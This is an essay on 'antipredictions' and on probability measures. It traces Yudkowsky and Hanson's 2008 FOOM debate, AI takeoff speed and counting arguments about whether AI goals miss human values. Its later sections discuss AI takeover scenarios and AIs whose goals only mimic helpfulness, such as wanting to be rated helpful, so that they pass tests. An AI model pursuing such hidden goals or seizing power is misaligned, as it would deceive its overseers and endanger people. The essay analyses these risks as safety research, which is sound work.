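# Antipredictions: forecasts that sound bold but hold across most possibilities

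## What is an antiprediction, and where does the idea come from?

An antiprediction is a forecast that sounds specific and startling but claims only that the outcome will fall outside a small region of the possibilities. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea in a blog post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, on 9 December 2008. He was debating the economist Robin Hanson at the time about how fast artificial intelligence might improve itself.

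Yudkowsky's first example comes from a news story about a new Australian lottery. A reporter asked a man on the street about his odds of winning, and he said, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't."

The man's mistake was in how he divided the possibility space, the set of all outcomes under consideration. In a lottery, that space contains every combination of balls that the lottery might draw. A partition divides the space into separate cases, and his had two, "win" and "not win". He then applied the principle of indifference, which gives cases equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. The principle suits a lottery, but he should have applied it to the individual combinations. If the lottery draws six balls from forty-five, there are 8,145,060 equally likely combinations. "Win" contains one of them and "not win" contains the rest, so his ticket has about one chance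 in eight million.

Yudkowsky describes antipredictions as lying close to a maximum-entropy prior, the starting probabilities that assume least beyond what one already knows. Entropy measures how widely probabilities are spread. It is the sum, in bits, of each probability *p* times log₂(1/*p*). For a finite set of cases with no other constraints, entropy is highest when every case is equally probable. For the 8,145,060 combinations, that maximum is about 23 bits. The man's answer puts half the probability on his own ticket and half across all the others, which gives only about 12.5 bits. He seems to be professing ignorance, but he would need about ten bits of information about the draw, which he doesn't have, to justify his answer.

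However, if we divide the possibilities into just two cases, fifty-fifty is the maximum-entropy answer. The mathematics of entropy doesn't determine how to divide them. In a lottery, the physical symmetry of the balls settles the choice, but philosophers have built paradoxes from cases where nothing comparable settles it.

The antiprediction in this example is "You won't win the lottery." A hopeful ticket-holder may protest that the forecaster has no evidence for this and cannot prove it. Both points are true, and neither helps, because the forecaster's confidence comes from the smallness of the winning region. The reasoning has four steps:

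1. Choose a possibility space.
2. Spread probability over it without favouring any part.
3. Notice a small region that looks large because people pay so much attention to it.
4. Forecast that the outcome will miss that region.

### Aliens, and an objection from evolution

Yudkowsky applies the same steps to television science fiction, where many aliens have two arms, two legs, an upright walk, five fingers on each hand and eyes where humans have them. If each feature independently had a one-in-four chance of appearing (an invented figure), one species in 1,024 would have all five. The prediction "They won't look like humans" therefore leaves almost every anatomy open, though it sounds like a specific claim about alien bodies.

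Yudkowsky makes a similar forecast about minds: if humans meet aliens, the aliens will have no sense of humour. To a human listener this sounds oddly detailed, as if he had attached a special "no humour" label to an otherwise normal mind. In his view, he has only placed the alien outside a "narrow hyperplane" in mind design space, his name for the set of all possible minds. Taken literally, a hyperplane has no volume, so a point chosen at random would be certain to miss it. Nobody has shown that a sense of humour is that rare among possible minds. A commenter under the post also objected that drawing axes for attributes such as humorous and non-humorous does not show which combinations any arrangement of atoms could realise.

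Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, raised the most useful objection. Evolution may produce helpful traits repeatedly, and if so, humans probably have a good share of them. His example was rhyme, which makes a poem easier to remember for any creature in which one word brings similar-sounding words to mind, even though it looks like a human quirk.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. If there are 1,000 possible traits, of which 10 are common (90 percent of evolved minds have each one) and 990 are rare (1 percent have each), a trait picked at random from the list has about a 2 percent chance of appearing in the next alien. A typical evolved mind has about nine of the common traits and ten of the rare ones, so nearly half of its traits are common. Picking from the traits humans are known to have therefore raises the chance that the next alien shares the trait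 to about 43 percent, even though humans are only one example.

A commenter replied that evolution almost certainly has many other ways to solve whatever problems humour solves, so few of the minds that could have benefited from humour would actually have it. (The comment states the comparison backwards, but its reasoning makes the intention clear.) The commenter added that many evolved minds, such as those of non-social creatures, would have no use for humour. These sensible points may well be enough to rescue the forecast about humour, but they are claims about how evolution works. After Shulman's objection, pointing to the size of mind design space could no longer settle the question.

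### The debate with Hanson

The wider argument was about FOOM, the participants' word for a very rapid rise in an AI's ability through self-improvement, also called a hard takeoff. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Much of their disagreement was about method. Hanson held that research on innovation and economic growth already supplied suitable abstractions, meaning simplified descriptions that keep only some features of a thing, which thousands of researchers had spent decades testing. In "Test Near, Apply Far" (3 December), he argued that new theories are far too easy to invent, and that people should test them on nearby cases, where they know a lot, before trusting them on distant ones.

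Yudkowsky asked in the comments how anyone could have anticipated human intelligence using only abstractions tested before it arrived. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might have had too little evidence to do a decent job.

The next day Yudkowsky published a fuller answer, "Underconstrained Abstractions". He objected that past data usually fit more than one abstraction. Moore's Law, the steady exponential growth in computing power, can be read as a function of calendar time, of rising investment, or of the effort of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three readings fit the same history, but they give different forecasts once the researchers themselves run on the latest chips, which is the case Yudkowsky cared about. So he wanted other ways of reasoning about events without precedent, and his post of 9 December lists the ones he used, including antiprediction.

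### Several routes to one conclusion

A disjunctive argument offers several separate reasons for a conclusion, any one of which would be enough. Yudkowsky tries to ask whether an outcome is allowed or prohibited, instead of asking what will happen. This leaves him with several stories where a bolder forecaster would tell one, which sounds weak. He quotes a remark, which Hanson and Yudkowsky credit to Robyn Dawes's 1988 book *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*, that lawyers avoid closing speeches of this kind. Prosecutors don't like to tell a jury that the defendant killed to hide an embezzlement, or out of jealousy, or over a blocked promotion, even though each story ends in first-degree murder and allowing for all three makes that conclusion more probable.

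If three independent routes lead to a conclusion and each has a 30 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. The conclusion therefore has about a 66 percent chance. An argument that needed all three routes to hold would have a chance of under 3 percent.

The gain is smaller when the routes are correlated. Suppose all three rest on a shared premise that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that if the premise is true, each route independently has a 60 percent chance of holding. Each route still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one holds falls to about 47 percent. If the three routes are the same argument in different words, that chance is only 30 percent.

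Yudkowsky's own routes to a hard takeoff show the difficulty. He compresses them into slogans that would fit on a T-shirt:

- Computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, so what happens when computers do the research?
- Humans resemble chimpanzees closely in brain design and are far more powerful, so the upward slope must be steep.
- Humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, so imagine an AI that suddenly acquires a thousand times as much power.

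He calls these "to some extent disjunctive". The qualification is needed because the second and third both rely on the comparison with chimpanzees. A commenter pointed out that bottlenose dolphins have brains of roughly human size but nothing like human power. Anyone persuaded by this objection would have to be less confident in the third slogan, which it directly challenges, and would probably trust the second less too.

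Yudkowsky uses the compression into slogans as a check, though he would not accept any of the slogans as a complete argument. He first works through the details to see whether the story holds together, then asks whether it still makes sense without them. If it does, the conclusion probably does not require all the details to be true.

A commenter named Phil thought that when critics said outcomes other than FOOM were possible, Yudkowsky kept answering with arguments that FOOM was possible while implying that they proved it inevitable. Hanson clarified in response that he put the chance of a single AI suddenly taking over the world, with hostile results, below 1 percent, and added that even a 1 percent risk is serious. Listing possible outcomes can't settle such a disagreement, because both sides can accept the same outcomes and assign them very different probabilities.

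### Three tests of confidence

Yudkowsky ends the post with three tests of how strongly he believes a forecast. He asks what he thinks he knows and why he thinks he knows it, and how worried he feels about having to write an excuse for being wrong. He also asks how indignant he would feel if events contradicted his analysis, and whether it would be like reading that Mars had begun to orbit the Sun in squares or, in a milder case, like waking up to find banks charging negative interest on loans.

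A commenter replied that the milder case had already happened, at least briefly, and linked to a *New York Times* markets story dated the day after the post. The first test requires the forecaster to give reasons. The other two measure the forecaster's confidence, which is worth knowing but doesn't show that the forecast is right.

A bet illustrates the second test. A commenter called "Unknown" predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI with no attention to its safety, that the world would not end, and that Yudkowsky's excuses would make interesting reading. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if this happened. Unknown paid the $10 and Yudkowsky confirmed the bet. Ignoring interest, those terms favour Yudkowsky only if the scenario has less than a 1 percent chance.

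### The wiki definition and "privileging the hypothesis"

The community site LessWrong later gave the term its own wiki entry, and the definition changed as people edited it. An early version by Vladimir_Nesov defined an antiprediction as confidence that an event will *not* happen, in contrast to a prediction that it will. This idea appealed partly because anyone who rules an event out can stop planning for it. But the definition is too broad, because it also covers an engineer who has inspected a bridge and is confident it will not collapse. That confidence comes from the inspection, not from counting possibilities.

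The September 2020 version of *Antiprediction* drops the "not" and keeps the other half of Yudkowsky's idea, that the statement sounds startling but "isn't far from a maxentropy prior". Its example is a process whose speed is almost entirely unknown, which might take anything from nanoseconds to centuries. Someone who spreads belief evenly over the factors of ten in that range can say that the process is very unlikely to take one to three years. That window covers about half of one of the range's eighteen or nineteen factors of ten, or roughly 2.5 percent. Yudkowsky's post has a similar example about how long an AI might take to pass from below human ability to far above it, though he called his version "pretty naive".

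The wiki entry also links antipredictions to an error that Yudkowsky named in 2009 in *Privileging the Hypothesis*. In his example, police in a town of a million people are investigating a murder with no fingerprints and no witnesses. A detective suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because he could have done it, and Mortimer becomes a suspect. If a witness then reports that the killer had brown hair, and Mortimer has brown hair, the police may feel that they have found the killer. But if 400,000 of the townspeople have brown hair, the chance that Mortimer is guilty has risen only from one in a million to one in 400,000.

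Yudkowsky argues that most of the work of finding a truth is identifying the few candidates that deserve attention. He imagines a billion boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Each bit of evidence halves the number of candidates, so it takes about 27 bits to get from a billion boxes to ten, and only four more for better-than-even odds of having the right one. The detective singled out Mortimer without doing that first, larger part of the work. The matching antiprediction, "It wasn't Mortimer," undoes this unjustified focus on him.

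### Vague forecasts and forecasts from evidence

Like a hedge, an antiprediction leaves nearly everything open, but there is a clear result that would refute it. Almost any future would fit "AI will bring surprises," while a single alien telling a joke would refute "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor." Still, the author of a safe antiprediction deserves little credit when it comes true. Someone who already considers every lottery combination equally likely learns less than a millionth of a bit from hearing that a particular ticket lost.

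An antiprediction and a forecast from evidence can have the same wording, but the forecaster's reasons differ. "That ticket isn't the winner" is an antiprediction before the draw, but a report when it comes from someone who has seen the balls come out. One would challenge the report by questioning the witness, and the antiprediction by arguing that the forecaster chose the wrong space of possibilities or spread probability over it in the wrong way, as Shulman did with humour.

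Hanson's reply on 10 December, "What Core Argument?", depends on this difference. Yudkowsky had emphasized that humans occupy a small part of the range of possible minds. Hanson compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He granted that evolution had probably left substantial improvements in the design of minds to be found, but he did not think the size of the space was relevant to how easily or quickly anyone would find many of them.

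## When does counting possibilities justify a forecast?

Hanson's complaint about mind design space would be a poor objection to the lottery forecast, because the number of possible combinations does fix the odds in a lottery. The operators design the draw to treat every combination alike. The balls have the same size and weight, and the machine tumbles them until nobody can predict which will come out. The philosopher of science John Norton makes the same point about dice in *Problems for Probability*. People make dice perfectly cubic and roll them vigorously, so each face has an equal chance.

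If one lottery ball were much heavier than the rest, there would still be 8,145,060 combinations, but they would no longer be equally likely. To turn the count into a probability, a forecaster also needs a measure, a rule that assigns probability to each part of the possibility space. In a lottery, the machine determines the measure, and anyone can check it against past draws. A measure is harder to justify when there is no such mechanism behind it.

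### Bertrand's chord and the cube factory

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic example in 1889. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If you pick a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random, what is the chance that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

- **Random endpoints.** Pick two points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The chord is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The chance is 1/3.
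- **Random distance.** Pick a radius, then a point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The triangle's sides lie half a radius from the centre, so the point must fall in the inner half. The chance is 1/2.
- **Random midpoint.** Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The point must fall inside a smaller circle with half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area. The chance is 1/4.

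Each method applies the principle of indifference correctly to something, and the question gives no reason to prefer one of them.

In a simpler example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. Spreading probability evenly over edge lengths gives a 1/2 chance that the next cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less. But the same cubes have faces of up to 4 square centimetres, and spreading the probability evenly over face areas gives 1/4. Spreading it evenly over volumes, which go up to 8 cubic centimetres, gives 1/8.

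*All Of The Supposed Paradoxes About The Principle Of Indifference Are Bogus*, a statistician's blog post, disputes that this is a paradox and derives the principle of indifference from the symmetry of logical constants. That derivation may work for a finite list of interchangeable cases, such as the faces of a die, but it is harder to see how it could settle whether to spread probability evenly over length or over volume.

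### Can anything pick out the right measure?

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that Bertrand's question has a single answer. The question doesn't specify the circle's size, position or orientation, so the answer shouldn't depend on them. If two people watch the same straws land on a floor and draw slightly different circles around them, the same rule should describe the chords in both. Jaynes showed that the random-distance method meets this requirement, which makes the answer 1/2. He and a colleague then threw broom straws at a circle, and the results fitted his answer.

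The straw experiment confirms the answer of 1/2 only for chords made by throwing straws. Spinning a pointer fixed to the rim of the circle would give 1/3. Critics have also found more than one way to express Jaynes's symmetries mathematically, and the alternatives give Bertrand's other answers.

Michael Huemer, a philosopher, proposed a different restriction in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009). He would apply indifference only to the most basic variables in the order of explanation. A cube's edge length seems to explain its volume, so his rule would favour 1/2. But suppose the factory pours a varying amount of molten metal for each cube and then shapes it. The volume then explains the edge length, and the answer becomes 1/8. Using Huemer's rule therefore requires knowing something about how the factory works.

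Other philosophers reject the principle. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), divides the attempted solutions into two strategies. One treats Bertrand's question as several different questions. The other, which Jaynes followed, looks for an extra constraint that leaves only one answer. Shackel thinks neither has succeeded, so the paradox still counts against the principle. But people must sometimes act without knowing the mechanism, and rejecting the principle leaves them without a starting probability.

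I think there is a useful middle position, which is to ask whether a forecast survives a change of measure.

 

The forecast that the next cube's edge will not be between 1.98 and 2 centimetres has a small chance of being wrong whether we spread probability evenly over length (about 1 percent), area (2 percent) or volume (3 percent). The forecaster therefore hardly needs to choose among the three. But the forecast would fail badly if the owners had set up the factory to make 2-centimetre cubes.

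### How people choose partitions

According to Yudkowsky, the man in the lottery story based his probabilities on how the possibilities were divided. Psychologists have found the same habit in experiments. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people about the same event in two ways. They asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, which suggests two cases, "Sunday" and "not Sunday". They also asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Across four studies, people's answers leaned towards 1/2 with the first wording and 1/7 with the second.

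This supports Yudkowsky's account of the error, but it applies to forecasters too, because a forecaster who uses a scale running from the shortest time in physics to the age of the universe is also using a partition.

### How long would a takeoff last?

Yudkowsky used an exponential time scale in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* Some people found it absurd that an AI might go from below human ability to far above it in under a week. He replied that a week is 10^49 Planck intervals (about 5 × 10^-44 seconds each). He argued that the durations that matter to humans, whose neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, are not special on an exponential scale.

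He then considered processors that perform two billion operations a second. An AI that FOOMs at all, he wrote, will probably need fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19, because the range between them isn't wide. At that speed, 10^15 operations take about six days and 10^19 take about 160 years, so his summary, "less than a week or more than a century", is a fair rounding.

To put a probability on it, we need a measure. He implies a log-uniform distribution, which gives each factor of ten the same probability. The range from the Planck time to the age of the universe spans about 61 factors of ten, and a week to a century covers 3.7 of them, or 6 percent. The table compares this with other measures. "Speed" here means one divided by the duration.

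| How the probability is spread | Under a week | A week to a century | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, Planck time to age of universe | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| Log-uniform, one second to 1,000 years | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Log-uniform, one day to 1,000 years | 15% | 67% | 18% |
| Uniform in time, one second to 1,000 years | 0.002% | 10% | 90% |
| Uniform in speed, one second to 1,000 years | 99.9998% | 0.0002% | Almost 0% |

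The 6 percent in the top row depends on including implausibly short durations. About 56 percent of the probability in that row goes to takeoffs that finish before a two-gigahertz processor could complete one operation. Starting the range at one second raises the chance of the middle region to 35 percent. Someone who thinks a large improvement needs at least one long experiment might start the range at one day, which makes the middle region the most likely of the three.

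The last two rows repeat the cube factory problem. Time and speed describe the same takeoffs, but treating all times as equally likely makes a takeoff of under a week almost impossible, while treating all speeds as equally likely makes it almost certain. The two-sided forecast does better, with at least a 65 percent chance in four of the five rows. But it fails in the remaining row, where the one-day minimum is a reasonable assumption.

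### From "either" to "under a week"

A later reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that only the two-sided claim is an antiprediction. A forecaster needs evidence to say "under a week" and drop "or over a century". This matters because Yudkowsky took a one-sided position in the wider debate, where he expected a fast rise in capability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate's predictions, quotes him defining fast as "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

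His post does link the two claims. He wrote that if an AI would take more than a century, one with a shorter timescale will overtake it. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because the fastest of several attempts tends to be faster than a typical one. Suppose three AIs start at about the same time and each draws its takeoff time independently from the log-uniform distribution between one second and 1,000 years. The chance that at least one takes under a week is 91 percent, compared with 55 percent for a single AI. But if the minimum is one day instead of one second, the chance rises only from 15 to 39 percent, and the fastest of the three has a 60 percent chance of taking between a week and a century.

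The draws may not be independent either. If takeoff is slow because intelligence is hard to improve, or because experiments take time, it will be slow for every AI. The 2023 review found that Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to use very different designs and share few improvements, while Hanson had expected designs to converge. By 2023 designs had largely converged on one kind of neural network. Projects that work in similar ways are likely to face similar delays, so adding more of them raises the chance of a very fast takeoff less than it would if they were independent.

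Yudkowsky offered his admittedly naive timescale argument as an illustration, so it would be unfair to treat it as his main case for FOOM. But Phil, the commenter who complained that "possible" had turned into "inevitable", noticed a related slip. Phil had suggested that progress to the first genius-level AI might happen on a human timescale. He thought Yudkowsky kept replying with a different claim, that progress must *eventually* become much faster than that.

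### Hanson's estimate

In 2008, Hanson put the chance of a sudden hostile takeover by a single AI below 1 percent, and by 2023 he had not moved towards Yudkowsky's view. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, he put the chance at "much less than one percent" because the scenario combines too many unlikely assumptions. Technologies rarely advance in one big jump or improve abilities broadly, and a single project rarely keeps one secret for long. The scenario also requires the AI to become an agent, its values to change radically, and its owners not to notice.

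Such a list can shrink a probability quickly. If, to use invented numbers, the three technological conditions each have a 20 percent chance, the other three each have a 50 percent chance, and all six are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.1 percent. But the conditions could easily be related. For example, a project that made one big jump in general ability would have a strong reason to keep it secret, which would make the combination more likely than if the conditions were independent.

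In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson drew his evidence from the history of innovation. He said that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly over time and that a few great papers do not dominate citations. This is also a kind of counting, but of past cases rather than possibilities. Its weak point is the assumption that self-improving AI belongs with those cases. Hanson also thought then that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks much too long.

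Hanson's estimate and Yudkowsky's forecast are also about different events. An AI could improve enormously in a week without taking over the world, and Hanson's 1 percent isn't an estimate of how likely that is.

### How fast has AI progress been?

The research group AI Impacts studied how long computers took to cross the human range in particular fields. In chess, they took about half a century to go from beginner level to beating the best players. In Go, they took about thirty years. In recognising objects in a large set of photographs, they went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

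Recent progress has been faster and much broader. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a human programmer would need for the programming tasks that models can complete. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this time rose from about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a factor of 1,440 in a little over three years. All these crossings took between a week and a century, a range that has a 6 percent probability under the broadest log-uniform distribution.

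There is now some evidence about AI speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the AI company Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on the analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence METR found most informative.

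The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit later. METR's confidential evidence may rule this out, but outsiders can't check it.

A similar question arises about OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the default explanation should be that two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, after OpenAI had struggled to scale up its training.

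If METR is right, the effect on research work must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra guesses about ten times.

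The same model gives a rough idea of what a one-week takeoff would require. Fitting ten years of algorithmic progress into a week means going about 520 times faster. With the computing power for experiments held fixed, that would take about 270,000 times as much labour, even if ideas did not get harder to find. Evidence could settle disputes about the square root or the role of experiments, but nothing comparable could settle whether to start the scale at the Planck time.

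This history doesn't directly test Yudkowsky's forecast, which is about an AI that improves itself. Humans improved the chess programs, at a pace that depended on their working hours, their funding and the computers they could buy. Yudkowsky expected those limits to matter much less once AI did the research. They still matter at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life".

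The gradual handover also makes it hard to say when the takeoff starts. If it started when Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, it has already lasted about a year, and "under a week" is wrong. If it starts only when AI does the research alone, it hasn't started yet. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That would be very fast compared with chess or Go, but unless the takeoff took less than a week, it would still fall in the range that the antiprediction ruled out.

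## Why would an AI's goals be expected to miss human values?

Yudkowsky's forecast about alien humour has a more serious counterpart, which is that an advanced AI will not share human values. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The space of possible minds is vast, and human minds fill only a tiny part of it.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.
3. The goals that humans would endorse fill a tiny part of the space of possible goals.
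4. Therefore, unless something selects strongly for that part, an AI's goals will probably fall outside it.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend it in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine someone who sells tiny titanium cubes to feed a family, can work out how to make them efficiently, and won't stop just because cubes are boring. A different mind could do the same calculations simply because its goal is to make cubes. It might understand ethics well enough to pass an exam and still have no motive to act ethically.

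The conclusion that an AI's goal will miss human values is an antiprediction, because it claims only that the goal will fall outside the small set of possible goals that fit those values, not which goal the AI will have. But it holds only if nothing selects strongly for that set, and AI companies do try to select for good behaviour.

### Possible, common and likely

People often treat three claims about minds with inhuman goals as one: that such minds are possible, that they make up most of mind design space, and that we will probably build one. The second claim would imply the third if every possible mind were equally likely to be built, like combinations in a lottery, but nobody chooses an AI that way.

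Yudkowsky mapped the space of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). All humans fit into a tiny dot inside a region of enhanced but still recognisable minds. Around that region lie the minds these might grow into, and then everything else, including most possible AIs. He considers minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are roughly two to the trillionth power such specifications, a number with about 300 billion digits. Each is another chance for a claim that *all* minds do something to be false, or for a claim that *some* mind does it to be true.

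A larger number of possible AIs doesn't necessarily make it more likely that one of them can do a given task. Alan Turing proved that no computer program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no AI can do this, however many AIs are possible.

A huge space of possible minds makes it easy for a rare kind to exist. Suppose only one specification in 10^1,000,000,000 gives a mind with a certain property. There would still be about 10^300,000,000,000 such minds. The same reasoning applies to kind minds and cruel ones, so it doesn't show which are more common. Yudkowsky concludes only that we should resist generalising about all possible minds. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a later reference article, asserts only that the space contains both AIs that make paperclips and nice ones.

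Yudkowsky made the second claim in 2013, when he wrote that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy, because it would be unlikely to come to want a diverse civilisation by accident. (A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it.) The blogger SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, treats this as nearly conclusive evidence that Yudkowsky fears an AI's goals will be drawn at random. That overstates the evidence, since the sentence describes what would follow *if* the goals were random.

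Yudkowsky and Soares do make the third claim in their 2025 book, writing that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to moving between this kind of claim and the much weaker claim that AIs with misaligned preferences are possible. The objection is fair when someone defends the stronger claim with arguments for the weaker one.

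### How much selection would be enough?

Suppose, for illustration, that one goal in a million is acceptable and all are equally likely at the start. The odds against an acceptable goal are then 999,999 to 1. Each bit of evidence for an acceptable goal doubles the odds in favour of one. Twenty bits multiply those odds by 1,048,576, which makes them about even, and seven more bring the probability to about 99 percent.

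Twenty bits is very little information. Even if only one goal in 2^1,000,000 were acceptable, the million bits needed to specify one would fit in a 125-kilobyte file, and AI companies train their models on far more data than that. So the rarity of acceptable goals is no great obstacle if the information is of the right kind.

Information helps identify an AI's goal only if it separates the wanted goal from its look-alikes. One AI might want to help people, while another wants people to rate it as helpful. Both will give a helpful answer in an ordinary test, so the answer is no evidence of which goal the AI has. Suppose 1,000 of the million goals lead to good behaviour in every test a company runs, and only one of those is acceptable. Passing the tests eliminates 999,000 goals and improves the chance from one in a million to one in a thousand, a gain of about ten bits. Repeating the same tests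 adds nothing. The other ten bits have to come from elsewhere, such as a situation in which the look-alikes behave differently.

The share of acceptable goals also depends on the AI's job. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that an AI's long-term goals would need to be almost exactly right if it were going to reshape the world around them without correction. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that such AIs could be safe even with fairly strange motives. He compares them to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but are often reliable enough to use.

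If 500 of the 1,000 surviving goals were safe in this weaker sense, an AI that passed the tests would have a 50% chance of being safe. But those odds would be terrible for a superintelligence, and Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives.

### Searching near what already exists

Gyges compares the argument from mind design space with creationist calculations about proteins. Creationists count the possible proteins, estimate that as few as one in 10^77 does anything useful, and conclude that evolution could never have produced one. The calculation assumes that a protein has to appear all at once, but evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins that detect red and green light in human eyes are about 96 percent alike, so getting one from the other is much easier than making either from scratch.

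AI developers also start from human text and earlier AI systems. Gyges concludes that the size of the whole space is irrelevant, because developers will never search most of it. The resemblance to creationist arguments is clear in *IABIED Book Review*, a sympathetic review of the 2025 book. It explains why a random goal would be bad for humans by describing shuffled metal parts forming a Boeing 747, a version of the creationists' best-known comparison.

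Gyges is right about the search, but in the example of the eye, a difference of 4 percent is enough to change which colour a protein detects, and a small change to an AI's design might likewise change its goals. Evolution also tested each protein directly, because animals with useless ones tended to leave fewer offspring. Developers mostly test how an AI behaves, which is a less direct test of its goals. Gyges claims only that the size of the space can't show that disaster is inevitable, not that AI is inherently safe.

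Similarly, of all the genomes that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet insects and vertebrates evolved legs separately, because legs help animals move on land. Anyone who forecast legless animals by counting genomes would therefore have been badly wrong. Critics who use this example add that the fraction of minds with a given trait depends on how one describes a mind, just as the answer in Bertrand's paradox depends on how one picks a chord.

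Defenders reply that the choice of description hardly matters here. Bertrand's methods give different answers about the chord, but nearly every reasonable measure would give human values a very small share of possible goals. Only a measure with detailed information about humans built into it would make them common. This is a good reply to the comparison with Bertrand. The forecast about cubes between 1.98 and 2 centimetres similarly held when the measure changed.

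It is a less convincing reply to the legs example. Nearly every simple measure over genomes might make legs rare too, but the environment supplied the missing information. "Nearly every measure" is also a count of measures, so it raises the same question about how to weight them.

Training on human text could greatly change the probabilities of different goals. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe "what these people want" to a mind with no concept of people, the probability of that goal is about one in 10^301. If a mind has already learned the concept and needs only 20 bits to refer to it, the probability is about one in a million. The same learning would also make look-alike goals, such as "what these people praise", easier to refer to and therefore more probable.

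Counting the possible goals gives us good reason to doubt that an AI would acquire human values by accident. But AI companies are aiming for those values without a reliable way to check the result, like factory owners who have set their machines to make 2-centimetre cubes but have no reliable ruler.

### Does the 2025 book depend on counting?

In their article on orthogonality, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the thesis doesn't imply anything about how hard it is to give an AI a particular goal. They address that question in the fourth chapter of their book, where they argue that gradient descent makes only "complex, weird, and unintended" preferences especially easy to instil. Gradient descent is the training method that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve its score.

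Carlsmith's reconstruction of the book's core argument starts from how AIs are trained and doesn't involve counting possible minds. In his version, current training methods will give AIs a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards. On this account, such AIs will most want a world that humans would find almost worthless, and a superintelligence would be able to create it.

The supplement also gives a causal reason to expect strange drives. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that empathy began as a shortcut. Apes had similar brains, so an ape could predict others by using its own brain as a model, and this made it wince at their injuries. An AI doesn't start with such a brain, so it has to learn about people without using itself as a model. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the explanation is speculative, but evidence about brains and training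 could count against it, while the size of mind design space could not.

Carlsmith doubts that AI motives will be that alien. AIs learn concepts such as honesty from human text early in training, so those concepts are available when later training shapes the AIs' behavior. Evolution had no similar way to make humans care about spreading their genes, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness.

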